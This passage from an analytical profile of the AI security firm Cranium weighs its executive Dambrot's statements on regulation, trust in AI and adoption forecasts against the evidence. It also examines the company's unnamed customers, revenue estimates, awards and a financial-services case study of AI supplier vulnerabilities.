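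That August, KPMG published a video of Dambrot talking with Kelly Combs, one of its managing directors. getAbstract's *AI Governance in the Agentic Era* (2025) summarises their view that AI vendors often sign pledges to build in security from the start but do not carry them out. They also said that little of the money going into AI was meant for security, and that risk committees often could not enforce their policies once systems were in use. These claims support the case for a product that checks suppliers and automates the rules, and KPMG was one of Cranium's investors.

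Dambrot has been more ambivalent about regulation. When Brett asked whether he worried that regulators would kill innovation, he answered "Absolutely". His main concern was "lumpy" regulation, with strict rules in Europe, a patchwork of state laws in America and, by his account, none planned in India. He expected companies to build AI where the rules were lightest, but named none that had moved. The EU AI Act also reduces the benefit of moving, because it covers systems sold in the EU wherever their developers are based. In mid-2024 he told Infinum that breaches could cost a company 7% of its turnover, against 4% under Europe's privacy law, and that almost every American state would probably have an AI law or executive order. Uneven rules are good for Cranium's business, because its software compares one system with several sets of rules.

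He also told Infinum that people trust AI more than they admit. He cited an experiment in which a robot got lost while guiding people through a building. When the researchers then simulated a fire, the people still followed the robot past the exit signs. This is good evidence that people can trust a machine they have just seen fail, but weaker evidence about how bank staff treat a chatbot. Dambrot had told Brett that he had never seen so much fear of a technology. Both claims can be true if people fear AI in general but rely on the tool they are using.

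Dambrot's boldest forecast, which he made to Brett, was that some business models would fail within three to five years because companies had delayed adopting AI. That period runs from about October 2026 to October 2028, so it is too early to judge the forecast, and he did not say how many failures would confirm it. In 2024 he added that adopting AI insecurely was almost as bad as being left behind. A company that accepts both arguments has to adopt AI quickly and pay to secure it, which would benefit Cranium.

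### Customers, revenue and results

Cranium's *Full Visibility and Control for Enterprise AI* (2026), a product sheet, claims customers among the largest companies in financial services, life sciences and telecommunications, but does not name them. The case study and the launch announcement for Detect AI don't name any customers either, though the announcement mentions a life sciences company in the Fortune 50. Large companies often forbid suppliers to use their names, so this is not suspicious, but it prevents outsiders from asking the customers what they think. Staff from several large companies worked on the 2023 guides, but those companies are not necessarily customers.

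Cranium does not seem to have published its revenue. Owler, a business directory, estimates that the company has annual revenue of $5 million to $25 million and 25 to 100 employees. These ranges are too wide to show much more than that Cranium is a small company.

The product sheet also lists awards, including a place on a 2025 list of 50 leading cybersecurity companies from Fortune and the investment firm Evolution Equity Partners, and recognition from Gartner as a "Cool Vendor". These awards show that industry observers have noticed Cranium, but do not measure how many weaknesses its software finds. The sheet's claim that Cranium was "built by experts behind MITRE ATLAS", a public catalogue of attacks on AI, has some basis. Dambrot told Infinum that Josh Harguess and a couple of others had joined from MITRE, where they had helped develop some of that work.

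The financial services case study gives the most detail on results. The customer examined 15 suppliers and found 54 AI models, 229 technologies and 57 vulnerabilities. That is an average of more than three models per supplier, so the customer plausibly had not known about all of them. The vulnerabilities are harder to interpret because Cranium credits the same 57 first to the code scan and then to the attack tests, and does not say how many were serious, how many were false alarms or how many the suppliers fixed.

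One example in the case study is also confusing. Cranium says that a model for judging customers' mood was vulnerable to "inference attacks", which put its accuracy at risk. In the practitioners' guide Dambrot helped produce, an inference attack extracts private information from a model, which threatens privacy rather than accuracy. Some of the recommended fixes, such as limiting how often someone can query the model, suit an inference attack, so the mistake may be only in the write-up.

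No independent test of Cranium's software seems to be public. The consultancy Protiviti describes the platform favourably, but it is a Cranium partner. In a useful test, outsiders would plant known weaknesses in AI systems, run Cranium's tools on those systems, and count the weaknesses found, weaknesses missed and false alarms.
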